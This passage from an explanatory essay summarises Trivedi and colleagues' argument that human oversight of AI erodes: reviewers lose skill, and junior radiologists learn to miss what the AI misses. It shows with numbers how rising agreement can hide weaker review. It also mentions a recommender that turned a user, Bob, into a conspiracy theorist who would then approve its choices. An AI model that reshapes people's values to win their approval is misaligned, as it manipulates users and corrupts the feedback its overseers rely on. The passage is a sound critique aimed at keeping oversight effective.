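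The reviewer's judgement may also have changed. Besides the loss of skill through disuse, Trivedi and colleagues' radiology example includes junior doctors who learn to read scans from the AI's annotations, and so may come to miss what the AI misses. They distinguish this from people's ordinary reactions to a system, because here people acquire their abilities in a world that already contains the system. They add that measuring how well the person and the AI perform together will not reveal this slower change in what people learn.

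The usual records can show rising agreement between an agent and its reviewer when the reviewer is only catching fewer errors. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions and a reviewer at first corrects 6 of them, so the two agree on 99.4 percent of cases. A few years later the reviewer corrects only 4 of the 10, and agreement has risen to 99.6 percent. A manager who took agreement as a sign of reliability might conclude that the reviews were no longer needed. Approval can mislead in the same way when an agent changes people's values. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would approve of its choices if it asked him.

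Trivedi and colleagues argue that reviewers need the skills, information and engagement to exercise real authority, as well as the formal right to intervene. They favour systems that offer options over systems that make the whole decision, and want developers to test the effects on human skills as part of ordinary evaluation. A hospital could have doctors record their own reading of some scans before they see the AI's, and compare these readings over the years with the patients' eventual diagnoses. The check would take up some of the time the AI was meant to save. The hospital would also find it harder each year to recruit doctors who had learned to read scans without AI.
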